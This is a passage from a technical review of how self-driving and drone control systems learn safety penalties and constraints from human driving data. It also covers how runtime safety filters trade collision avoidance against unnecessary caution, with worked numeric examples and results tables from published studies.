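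The collisions in the overtaking test by Li, Kooij and Spaan were probably due to a failure of training. The cost limit allowed an unsafe event in 0.1 percent of drives, but the COX-Q policy had collisions in 5 percent. Even if some of these were unavoidable in the simulator, the policy was much less safe than the objective already required. More training, more dangerous scenes or a gradually increasing penalty would address the training failure more directly than a higher final penalty weight.

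Missing situations are a particular problem for policies that learn from recorded traffic. *RCG* (2025) notes that large driving datasets consist overwhelmingly of normal behaviour, and that critical interactions remain rare or absent even after researchers select the riskier scenes. It therefore adds examples from real crashes when training a model to judge how dangerous a scene is.

Training in a simulator can leave the same gap, as it did for the lane-changing policies of Krasowski and colleagues. The action mask kept these policies out of dangerous situations during training, and they crashed often without it. Raising the crash penalty from 100 to 100,000 would have made no difference, because the mask would still have kept them from incurring it in training.

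## Safety terms in rewards learned from human driving

In most of the rewards described so far, a person chose the penalty for a collision. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the weights from recordings of human drivers, which avoids the trial and error that Knox and colleagues criticised. But careful drivers seldom crash, so the recordings contain little evidence about the events that a safety weight is supposed to penalise.

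### Fitting weights to human trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the most widely used version of the method on noisy recordings of real driving, to model which routes people prefer. Every trajectory τ that a driver could take has a list of features f(τ), such as its average speed, its hardest braking and its smallest distance to another vehicle. The reward is the weighted sum of the features, and the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

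P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / (sum of exp(w · f(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′)

A trajectory whose reward is one point higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, and a trajectory whose reward is two points higher is about 7.4 times as likely. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average features of the recorded driving. This one has the highest entropy, which means it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

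*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data* is a typical application. The paper, published in 2020, uses morning traffic on US Highway 101, from a dataset of nearly 3,000 vehicles. The program fits the weights in four steps:

1. It averages the features of the human trajectories.
2. It generates other trajectories that each driver could have taken and computes their features.
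3. It uses the current weights to calculate how probable each trajectory is, and from this the average features that the model expects.
4. It changes each weight in proportion to the human average minus the model's average, and returns to step 3 until the two agree.

A safety feature gets its weight the same way as any other feature. If drivers leave 1.5 metres beside parked vehicles on average and the model predicts 1.2 metres, training increases the weight on clearance.

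### Three ways past a van

Suppose the fitted reward gives 2 points for passing a parked van with plenty of room, 1 point for a close but safe pass, and −5 points for hitting it.

| Trajectory | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 2 | 7.39 | 73.1% |
| Close but safe pass | 1 | 2.72 | 26.9% |
| Collision | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,500 |

This may be good enough as a description of human drivers, but it would be a terrible policy, because a car that picked its trajectory at random with these probabilities would hit one in every 1,500 vans it passed. The colliding trajectory's reward would have to be about −18.4 to bring the probability of a collision down to one in a billion. That probability also depends on how many of the candidate trajectories hit the van. If the program generated 50 different trajectories that hit it, each with a reward of −5,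 their combined probability would be about 3 percent.

A planner can avoid this by always taking the trajectory with the highest score. The car then chooses the wide pass every time, whether a collision is worth −5 or −500, because only the ranking matters. This works only if the ranking is right. If the network fails to recognise the van and scores the collision at 3, the car will drive into the van, and will do so again whenever the same situation produces the same error.

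### What recordings without crashes leave open

The wide pass earns one more point because drivers chose it 2.7 times as often. They may have preferred it because the close pass left too little time to react to an opening door, or because they found the close pass unpleasant even though they knew it was safe. A reward fitted on streets where drivers had a choice would be the same in both cases. The difference matters on a narrow street where only the close pass is possible, because the car should wait if the pass is dangerous and usually go if it is only unpleasant.

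The recordings contain even less information about how large the penalty for a crash should be. Suppose one feature is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Its average in the human recordings is zero, and its average under the model is always slightly above zero, so step 4 lowers the weight every time and the weight never reaches a best value. The final penalty depends on when the engineers stop training, or on a limit they set.

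More data improves the estimate of the collision penalty only slowly. If the reward for a collision is −5, the probability of seeing no collision in 1,000 recorded passes is 51 percent. If the reward is −10, the probability is 99.6 percent. The larger penalty makes a collision about 150 times less likely, but 1,000 passes without a collision are only weak evidence that the penalty is 10 rather than 5. For each further point of penalty, the program needs about 2.7 times as many recordings to reach the same confidence.

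### DriveIRL: a learned score behind a safety filter

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled this weakness by leaving the most basic safety decision to a rule. They worked at Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars, and describe their system, DriveIRL, as the first planner based on inverse reinforcement learning to drive a car in dense city traffic. It works in three stages:

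1. A generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, with accelerations from −5 to 1.5 m/s².
2. A safety filter removes every trajectory that fails a fixed test.
3. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The filter assumes that the car follows the trajectory for one second and then brakes, building up gradually to 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the trajectory if the distance to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres.

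At 15 m/s, the speed limit on the Las Vegas Strip, a car that holds its speed behind another needs a gap of about 29 metres to pass this test, or a little more with the gradual build-up. The filter assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s², which is mild compared with the 8 m/s² used in the examples of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. But it also assumes that its own car brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s². If the vehicle ahead braked at 8 m/s², the car could still avoid it by braking at about 4 m/s².

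The scoring network uses features such as the time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the maximum jerk and the speed limit. It converts each feature into a score between −1 and 1, multiplies the score by a learned weight and adds up the results. The time-to-collision score can therefore change the total by no more than twice its weight, however bad the predicted crash.

The dataset contains 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, three fifths of which were used for training. The driving fits the description of human driving as uneventful. The car never moved in 29 percent of the scenes, and it followed another vehicle with a time gap below 1.7 seconds in only 6 percent. In the test scenes, the human driver never came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.

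Phan-Minh and colleagues changed parts of the scoring model and tested each version in 1,000 ten-second simulated scenes, without using the filter to choose among trajectories during the drive.

| Scoring model | Collisions | Came within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Without time to collision | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Without distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | 0.4% | 3.5% |
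| Trained on possibly unsafe examples | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The generated trajectories never include the exact one the human drove, so training uses the closest candidate as the example to imitate. That candidate can still end too near another vehicle. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore removed possibly unsafe candidates before choosing the example. Without this step, collisions rose from about 1 to 36 in 1,000 scenes, as the last row shows. Much of the safety that the model appeared to learn from human driving thus came from a rule that engineers applied to the training data.

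Without the time-to-collision feature, the share of scenes in which the car made progress along its route fell from 98.8 to 95.8 percent. A learned safety term can evidently improve both safety and progress when it gives the network information that no other feature contains.

Another test compared the complete model with two simple planners on 3,000 scenes. The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula that sets acceleration to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

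| Planner | Collisions | Came within 1.5 m | Deviation from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 3.96 |

The filter removed about two thirds of the remaining collisions, but the counts were small, falling from about nine to about three. Progress fell from 98.6 to 97.1 percent. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so the simulation probably made the planner look less safe than it was.

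Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Strip, and the safety driver intervened twice because of how it drove. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the test rules required it, for example at construction zones. Two interventions in so few miles are not enough to show that the filter made a difference.

### TreeIRL: a search for better candidates

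DriveIRL's generator proposes the same range of accelerations in every situation, so most of its trajectories are unsuitable, and sometimes the filter rejects all of them. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also from Motional, replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to examine possible Go moves.

The system controls only speed, and the car stays on the centre line of its lane. The search plans eight seconds ahead in half-second steps and chooses one of five values of jerk at each step, which allows about 150 billion sequences. It explores 400 branches, concentrating on those that have scored well so far, and passes on 100 trajectories. A network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving with the maximum-entropy method then picks the trajectory that looks most human.

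Engineers wrote the reward for the search by hand, and it contains two safety terms. At each step, the penalty for hitting the vehicle ahead is 10 times the square of the difference in speed, and the penalty for being less than 2 metres behind it is 10 times the square of the shortfall. Driving below the speed limit is penalised by 0.1 for every metre per second below the limit. With these weights, the penalty for standing 1 metre behind another car is 10 points per step, the same as for hitting it at 1 m/s. Collisions are penalised but not forbidden, so the candidates are "safe" only in the sense that the penalty steers the search towards trajectories without collisions.

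TreeIRL and both versions of DriveIRL collided in about 1 percent of 7,051 simulated scenes from Las Vegas. Tomov and colleagues therefore looked separately at 134 difficult scenes in which another vehicle suddenly cuts in, and then tested four planners on public roads for a total of 536 miles. The table gives the collision and comfort figures for the cut-ins, followed by the road results.

| Planner | Collisions | Drives within comfort limits | Miles on the road | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of slow driving |
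|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 31% | 84% | 115.8 | 7.7 | No reports |
| DriveIRL without filter | 34% | 86% | 64.3 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 16% | 75% | 87.9 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| TreeIRL | 19% | 87% | 268.4 | 17.9 | 134.2 |

The filter halved DriveIRL's collisions in the cut-ins, but the car braked more abruptly. Adding the learned score to the search reduced collisions from 31 to 19 percent, although the score was meant to make the driving more human. So the recordings contained useful information about safety in these scenes. This is because they often show drivers reacting to cut-ins, though they almost never show what happens when a driver reacts too late.

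Tomov and colleagues write that TreeIRL was almost two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL on the road. That ratio fits only takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle being followed, which happened every 2.6 miles with DriveIRL and never with TreeIRL. Counting all safety takeovers, TreeIRL went about 12 times as far between them as DriveIRL without the filter, and 2.6 times as far as DriveIRL with it. Safety drivers took over whenever the driving seemed unsafe, and later simulations showed that many of the takeovers were not needed to prevent a crash. The planners also used different software to smooth their trajectories. TreeIRL was clearly the best of the four planners, but it still needed a takeover every 18 miles, which is far too often for driverless operation.

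The paper suggests replacing the hand-written search reward with one learned from data. This would remove the system's explicit collision penalty, and recordings without crashes could not supply a reliable new value for it.

### Learning what drivers refuse to do

Other researchers try to learn a constraint from the recordings instead of a penalty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as using a record of experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they respect. A learned reward can also penalise unsafe behaviour, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, but treating safety explicitly makes it easier to transfer what the program has learned to new tasks.

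The usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible within the current constraints, then tightens the constraints wherever that policy gains reward by doing something no expert did. If driving over the pavement would save ten seconds and nobody in the recordings does it, the pavement is probably forbidden. According to *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), the main difference from inverse reinforcement learning is that the policy in the first step has to respect a constraint while it maximises reward.

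In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) found, in theory and in experiments, that such a constraint marks the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where it has already happened. These are the states outside Ω\*, the largest set of states from which the car can avoid every failure, so this kind of learning aims at the same boundary as the methods that compute the safe action set.

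The learned constraint, however, depends on the braking ability of the recorded cars. If they can brake at 6 m/s², the constraint at 20 m/s should begin 33 metres from a stationary truck. A car that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, so the same constraint would let it get too close.

### A guarantee from safe demonstrations

The two-step algorithm works only if the recorded drivers' reward is known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement. Its method, CoCoRL, assumes that drivers have different destinations and preferences but respect the same limits on expected costs, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features.

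Under these assumptions, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. Suppose one safe driver spends an average of 2 seconds per drive above the speed limit and 6 seconds close to other cars, while another spends 6 seconds speeding and 2 seconds close. A policy that averages 4 seconds of each must be within the limits. CoCoRL accepts all such mixtures and rejects everything else. It even rejects a policy with 1 second of each, because it has no information about which features are dangerous. With only these two drivers to learn from, no larger set is certain to be safe. The accepted set grows as varied demonstrations are added.

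Lindner and colleagues also prove that a learned penalty cannot always replace a constraint. Suppose two drivers may speed on at most half of their trips, and speeding is worth 3 points to one and 1 point to the other. As in the example by Massiani and colleagues, only a penalty equal to the gain from speeding fits such a limit. The penalty would have to be 3 points for the first driver and 1 point for the second, so no shared penalty explains how both drive.

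They tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection, with artificial demonstrations. In one test, the program learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. The policies it found stayed within the limits in every setting, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high returns. When the set of accepted policies was small, the program occasionally failed to find one, and the car then stood still in front of the intersection.

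Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to others. They did so more often when the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size for the new reward.

CoCoRL's guarantee requires that all demonstrations be safe and that someone choose the features. When the program estimates average features from a limited number of drives, the guarantee holds only approximately and with high probability. It covers only expected costs, so, like any limit on an average, it permits rare disasters.

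### Staying close to the demonstrations

*Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that does not try to identify the constraint. The program receives the task reward, and a network estimates the probability that a state belongs among those the human demonstrators visited. Unfamiliar states receive a penalty equal to the logarithm of that probability, which is −0.7 for a probability of 50 percent and −4.6 for 1 percent. Training also discourages the policy from assigning an unfamiliar state a higher value than a similar state in the demonstrations.

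The SafeQIL experiments used four robot tasks in Safety Gymnasium, each with 40 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the robot with a keyboard. The baseline was SAC, the same basic learning algorithm without any safety information. The human demonstrators had a cost of zero in every task.

| Task | Cost, SAC → SafeQIL | Reward, SAC → SafeQIL | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 49 → 34 | 27.5 → 5.3 | 11.4 |
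| Circle | 392 → 29 | 58.8 → 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Button | 299 → 70 | 19.5 → −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push | 245 → 57 | 1.5 → −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 93 percent, but in three of the four tasks it earned less reward than the human demonstrators and still broke constraints that they had respected. Methods that infer an explicit constraint were no more reliable. One of them, VICRL, cut the cost on Circle to 5 with about the same reward as SafeQIL, but its cost on Goal was 63, higher than with no safety information.

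SafeQIL offers no guarantee comparable to CoCoRL's. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that unfamiliar states are valued no higher than demonstrated ones if the program can classify each state as either safe or unsafe. Their network outputs a probability instead, and they acknowledge that the result may then fail. They also name the coverage of the demonstrations as a limitation. The network can classify a safe manoeuvre that nobody recorded as just as unfamiliar as a dangerous one, and the policy will then tend to avoid both.

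## Whether removing actions also makes the car too cautious

Safety filters can also block safe manoeuvres. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not reduce a policy's performance, but such a filter needs Ω\*, the largest set of states from which the car can avoid every failure. Nobody can compute Ω\* for a busy street. Engineers therefore build filters around a smaller set they can verify, known as an *inner approximation*. If the filter's assumptions hold, every action it allows is safe, but it also rejects some safe actions.

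A slightly cautious assumption can remove a large part of the safe set. The car travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from a stationary truck, can brake at up to 6 m/s², and its safe accelerations run from −6 to 0.92 m/s². If engineers allow for worn tyres and design the filter for braking at 5 m/s², the filter accepts only accelerations of −2.4 m/s² or below. It rejects about half of the safe range, and the car has to brake even though it could safely have held its speed.

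Worst-case assumptions about other road users remove even more actions. On a busy street, the reachable sets of those road users soon cover all the space in front of the car, and stopping may be the only action the filter can still verify as safe. The car can stay stopped for a long time because traffic keeps coming.

### A slow vehicle that blocks two lanes

*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) describes an everyday situation in which planning with reachable sets makes a self-driving car too cautious. The car is about to pass a slow vehicle in the next lane. The slow vehicle might change lanes, speed up or slow down, so within a few seconds its reachable set covers both lanes. Passing takes longer than that, so every trajectory past the slow vehicle crosses the reachable set, and the car has to brake and stay behind a vehicle in another lane.

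A human driver would carry on, because the slow vehicle cannot block both lanes at once. The car's lane remains free if the slow vehicle stays where it is, and the other lane becomes free if it moves over. No single trajectory is safe in both cases, but the driver can wait to see which one happens.

Da's method gives the car the same freedom by planning a *strategy*, which contains one trajectory for each possible future. A strategy has to meet two conditions:

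- Each trajectory avoids a collision in its own future.
- The trajectories for two futures are identical until the car can tell those futures apart, which is when they diverge plus a delay for sensing.

Such a strategy is provably safe. At any moment, the car has observed part of the real future. The strategy prescribes the same movement up to that moment for every future that matches those observations. The real future is one of them, so whichever one the car follows, it is also following the trajectory for the real future, which avoids a collision.

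The conventional check is stricter, because it requires one trajectory that avoids a collision in every future. Da points out that a car typically replans every tenth of a second, so it follows only about 1 percent of a ten-second trajectory. Strategies let the planner verify more of the true safe action set, Ω\*. They do not change the set itself, which already allows for the car's later reactions.

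Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the slow vehicle at 1 m/s, and the car can brake at 6 m/s² after a sensing delay of 0.1 seconds. If the slow vehicle pulls out, the gap shrinks by 7.7 metres before the car slows to the same speed. While the gap is larger than that, the car can safely hold its speed and brake later if it has to. At a shorter distance, it needs the other lane as an escape route.

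Da tested both kinds of planner with the same reachable sets, using 100 variations of each scene.

| Scene | Result | Single trajectory | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | Car goes first | 11.6% | 35.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle turns left | Car goes first | 33.8% | 57.4% |
| Passing a slow vehicle | Car gets past | 0% | 100% |
| Merging into dense traffic | Car merges before the fourth vehicle passes | 30% | 88% |
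| Merging into dense traffic | Collision | 16% | 5% |

The strategy planner collided only in the merging scene, where the scripted traffic sometimes trapped the car between a braking vehicle and one that did not brake. It averaged 9.9 m/s while passing the slow vehicle, compared with 5.0 m/s for the single-trajectory planner. Both planners used the same reachable sets, so these results are good evidence that much of the caution comes from how planners use them.

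The tests, however, used simple scenes in a proprietary simulator. Each scene had few possible futures, and the slow vehicle never pulled out directly in front of the passing car. The guarantee also holds only if the real future is among those the planner considered and the car can keep observing. If its sensors fail after planning, the car can't tell which trajectory to follow. To stay safe, it would then need a trajectory that avoids every reachable set, which may not exist.

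### Learning how other drivers behave

A strategy still prepares for everything that other vehicles could physically do. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, suggested using data to narrow this down to what drivers really do in dangerous situations. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, developed the idea into a method with three steps:

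1. They collect recordings of drivers who avoided each other safely. They assume that such drivers always keep a way out, and so remain in a controlled-invariant set.
2. They fit a limit on how quickly these drivers let their safety margin shrink. The limit should allow the recorded behaviour and as little else as possible.
3. They compute the safe set with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but the opposing driver may choose only actions that leave the car a response within the fitted limit.

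Suppose another car is driving alongside, 2 metres away. If it can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², it could hit the self-driving car in 0.8 seconds. If the recordings show that drivers never close more than half of the remaining gap in a second (a simplified version of the fitted limit), the cars will be at least a metre apart after one second and at least half a metre apart after two.

Leung and colleagues applied the method to pairs of cars weaving between motorway lanes, with a horizon of two seconds. Under the worst-case assumption, 10.92 percent of the possible states on their grid were unsafe. With the learned limit, 1.30 percent of the grid changed from unsafe to safe. Another 0.15 percent became unsafe, probably because the self-driving car has to respect the limit too.

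They also tried the simpler assumption that both cars brake fully without steering. This changed the classification of 1.52 percentage points of states from unsafe to safe, and of 2.52 points from safe to unsafe. A fixed assumption about behaviour can therefore allow too many actions in some situations and too few in others.

The figures count grid points, so they don't measure how often drivers get into such states. On recorded motorway traffic, the learned limit raised the average safety value only from 4.30 to 4.42.

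The learned limit also weakens the guarantee. In a state that is safe under the worst-case assumption, the car can avoid a collision for the next two seconds whatever the other driver does within physical limits. With the learned limit, this holds only if the other driver stays within that limit. In the 1.30 percentage points of states newly classified as safe, a driver who exceeds the limit could still force a collision. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel may exceed it, and recordings of safe driving contain no examples of that. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes a similar compromise but uses fixed rules instead of learned limits.

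### Sampling possible escapes

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that checks each proposed action by simulation instead of computing a safe set in advance. The filter simulates several hundred ways of continuing after the action. If at least one is free of collisions, the filter accepts the action and stores the best continuation as a backup. Otherwise, the vehicle follows the backup stored earlier. The vehicle stays safe as long as the filter accepts the first action and every continuation ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safe, such as a standstill.

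They tested the filter on a learned controller that sets the acceleration of every vehicle at an intersection without traffic lights. Each row of the table covers 100 test cases.

| Vehicles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8% |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21% |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38% |

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also intervened in cases that would have ended without a collision. If the intervention rate is the share of cases with at least one intervention, there were at least 4, 9 and 23 such cases. Without the filter, the car did not collide in these cases, so a safe continuation existed at every step. The filter therefore rejected at least one safe action in each case, either because it did not sample the safe continuation or because it could not verify how that continuation ended.

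The paper limits how restrictive the filter can be by setting a minimum number of samples N:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

When the filter intervenes, at most a fraction ε of the continuations it could have drawn are safe, and this bound fails with probability at most β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the filter needs 757 samples. The filter can still intervene when safe continuations exist but are rare. If only one continuation in a thousand is safe, 757 samples will include no safe continuation 47 percent of the time.

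The choice of samples matters more than their number. In a test with one robot among obstacles, 20 times as many samples reduced the number of positions where the filter intervened by only 4 percent. Spreading the samples over several routes, instead of concentrating them around one, reduced it by almost 20 percent. With samples concentrated around one route, the filter left the robot stuck before reaching its goal, the same problem as the stopped car. Park and colleagues say that their bound is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness, because it depends on how the filter draws its samples.

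The intersection test leaves out the main difficulty of real traffic, because the filter plans for all the vehicles together and can make any of them give way. With human drivers, it would need continuations that are safe whatever those drivers do, and it would probably find fewer. The paper does not report how long the vehicles took to cross, so it is unknown how much the unnecessary interventions delayed them.

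### Correcting an undertrained policy

In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) tested whether a filter can make up for a bad policy. They deliberately stopped training before the policy could stay on the road. Their filter uses a control barrier function to keep the vehicle away from the road's edge and corrects the policy's actions by projection. In 30-second simulations on four maps, the unfiltered policy hit the road's edge an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times. With the filter, it had no collisions.

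The filter uses the exact shape of the road but only approximates the shape of the vehicle, by covering it with three circles. The simulated model car is 8 centimetres wide, and the circles are 9.6 centimetres across. In the same proportion, the filter would treat a car 2 metres wide as 2.4 metres wide and keep it out of some gaps that it could fit through. Using more circles would reduce the excess width but take longer to compute.

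This experiment shows that a filter can prevent collisions without a well-trained policy, but it provides little evidence about whether the filter makes a car too cautious. Xu and colleagues report neither how often the filter intervened nor how far the vehicles travelled. There were no other vehicles, and the model car could accelerate and brake at 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration due to gravity. Xu and colleagues warn that under tighter control limits, sudden changes in the road's shape could leave the filter with no action that meets its conditions.

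### A filter that did worse than no filter

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) studies small delivery drones that keep apart by changing speed. Once a second, a learned policy slows a drone down, holds its speed or speeds it up. Two drones have a near miss if they come within 100 metres of each other. Zongo and Wei trained the policy with accurate satellite positions and tested it with errors of up to 60 metres in each coordinate.

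Their action filter works out the most dangerous positions and speeds that are consistent with an assumed error. It then calculates a safety score for each pair of drones:

score = distance² − 100² − α × distance × closing speed

The filter changes the policy's action if the score would fall too quickly during the next second. The setting α, in seconds, sets the weight of the closing speed in the score. For two drones that are 500 metres apart and closing at 30 m/s, the score is 165,000 if α is 5 and −60,000 if α is 20. A negative score counts as unsafe, even though the drones would take 13 seconds to come within 100 metres of each other and may be on courses that never bring them that close.

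The filter did not measurably change the number of near misses in the main tests. With α at 20 seconds, the drones did worse than without a filter. In one setting with a very large assumed error, the filter changed almost every decision when the actual errors were small, but the drones were no safer.

Zongo and Wei attribute this to the filter checking only one second ahead, while the policy has learned to resolve an encounter over many steps. For example, the policy might speed up a drone so that it clears a crossing before another arrives. If the filter slows the drone down halfway through, both drones could reach the crossing together. The problem was worse because the researchers designed the score by hand, the policy had never trained with the filter, and the three possible actions allowed only coarse corrections.

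This explanation is supported by results from an alternative method, which gives the policy the same worst-case positions as input and lets it choose its own response. Near misses fell from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation, so the estimate of the danger was useful and the problem was overriding the policy. When the satellite positions were accurate, however, this method increased near misses from 0.02 to 0.08. It also relies entirely on the policy to respond well, whereas an action filter can in principle offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy.

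For cars, the result is a reason to be wary of simple rules for distance and closing speed that engineers add to a finished policy. It applies less to filters that check a complete escape manoeuvre, such as the lane-changing filter of Krasowski and colleagues, which worked well even with policies trained without it. A car can also adjust its braking finely and stop as a fallback, whereas the simulated drones could not fly slower than 7.5 m/s.

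### Wrong assumptions and missing obstacles

A filter can also be too permissive, because its guarantee holds only if its information is correct. Suppose the road to the stationary truck is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², but the filter assumes 6 m/s². The filter lets the car hold 20 m/s until the truck is about 33 metres away. Even braking as hard as it can, the car then hits the truck at 11.5 m/s (42 km/h). A filter that always assumed a wet road would prevent this crash, but on a dry road it would make the car brake 17 metres too early.

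Engineers have to make the same choice about sensor errors. Zongo and Wei gave the policy worst-case positions based on an assumed error of 6 metres. When the real error was 15 metres or more, near misses were almost as common as without any correction.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) reports that, in tests on a full-size electric car, the filter kept the car within its limits even when the assumed grip did not match the real road. But all the tests were on dry pavement at a closed site, so they do not cover the dangerous case in which the filter assumes a dry road and the road is icy.

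An obstacle is harder to allow for when it is missing from the filter's input. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with a block in a random place. The camera image showed the block, but the filter used a compressed version that a network had learned for planning, and this version contained almost no trace of the block.

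Mootz and colleagues set the filter to accept about 2 percent of all hazardous actions. It accepted 1.8 percent overall, but 15.3 percent of those that were hazardous only because of the block. They also tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

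The same gap in the filter's information therefore caused both unnecessary rejections and missed hazards. Changing the threshold would reduce one error but increase the other, so reducing both requires better information about the block.

### Counting rejected safe actions at an equal collision rate

How often a filter intervenes, which researchers often report, is an unreliable measure of caution. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares two filters on a robot arm. The filter that looked ahead began to correct the arm's movement 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the arm came closest to the obstacle, while the filter that used only distance began about 0.1 seconds before. The arm avoided a collision with both filters, but the earlier corrections were gentler and reduced the distance the arm travelled near the obstacle. An early intervention can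 therefore disturb the movement less than a late one.

Intervention rates also vary by chance. In tests on the full-size car, the rate differed by 23 percentage points between two consecutive drives with the same assumed grip.

Reporting interventions together with collisions is more informative. *ConDR* (2026) does this for simulated aircraft, vehicles and a quadcopter. Its learned safety values led to the lowest collision rates of the methods tested, and in most tests it intervened almost exactly as often as an earlier learned method. For the quadcopter, it intervened in 1.4 percent of steps, compared with 0.6 percent for the earlier method. Better knowledge of the boundary can evidently prevent collisions without many more interventions.

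Mootz and colleagues come closest to directly measuring unnecessary caution. They gave three filters the same 2 percent target for accepted hazards and counted the safe actions each one rejected. They then used each filter to check the same planner as the planner steered the ball to a goal.

| Filter's input | Safe actions rejected | Goals reached | Drives ending in contact with a wall or the block |
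|---|---|---|---|
| Image compressed for planning | 30.2% | 39% | 4% |
| Image compressed for planning and safety | 31.8% | 32% | 1% |
| Image compressed separately for safety | 16.1% | 72% | 7% |
| No filter | None | 72% | 48% |

The filter with its own safety input rejected about half as many safe actions as the other two filters, and with that filter the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter. This is evidence that filters with the same target can differ greatly in how cautious they are. The difference disappeared when all three were set to accept 20 percent of hazards, so a fair comparison has to cover several levels of risk.

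The ball had the most contacts under the least restrictive filter, which limits the comparison. The researchers had matched the filters on the share of hazardous actions they accepted in a set of random movements, not on the collision rate with the planner in control. A ball that keeps moving also has more opportunities to hit something than one the filter has stopped.

A test for cars could use the same comparison as for safety terms, with equal collision rates and a computed safe set as the reference. For a filter, researchers would count how many of the policy's proposed actions it rejected even though they were in the safe set. They would count only proposed actions because forbidding full acceleration towards a truck doesn't make the car more cautious if the policy never tries it. A policy trained with a safety penalty has no rejected actions to count, so they would count how often it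 slowed down needlessly. Park and colleagues already have half of this measurement for their intersection, since they know which of their test cases would have ended safely without the filter.

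## What the reward should contain once unsafe actions are removed

Even a cautious filter usually leaves the car several actions, and the reward determines which of them the policy learns to prefer. In the stationary truck example, a filter accepts both full braking, which could startle the driver behind, and slight acceleration, which would gain almost no time before the car had to brake hard. The reward therefore still needs terms for progress, comfort and courtesy (for example, not forcing other drivers to brake).

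### Two rewards behind the same filter

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, trained policies to turn at a simulated intersection without signs. Every 0.2 seconds, the car either waits or goes with one of three accelerations. A program predicts each vehicle's path, assuming it holds its speed, and adds a margin for error that grows with time. The program masks an acceleration if the car's predicted region would overlap another vehicle's before the turn is complete.

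One reward gave 1 point for completing the turn and subtracted 0.1 for every time step in which another vehicle braked. The other gave 0.1 × (d − 10) points, where d is the smallest distance in metres between the car and any other vehicle, and applied a penalty if the car had not turned within 20 seconds. Neither reward had a term for collisions, and there were none in the 20,000 simulated turns used to train each policy.

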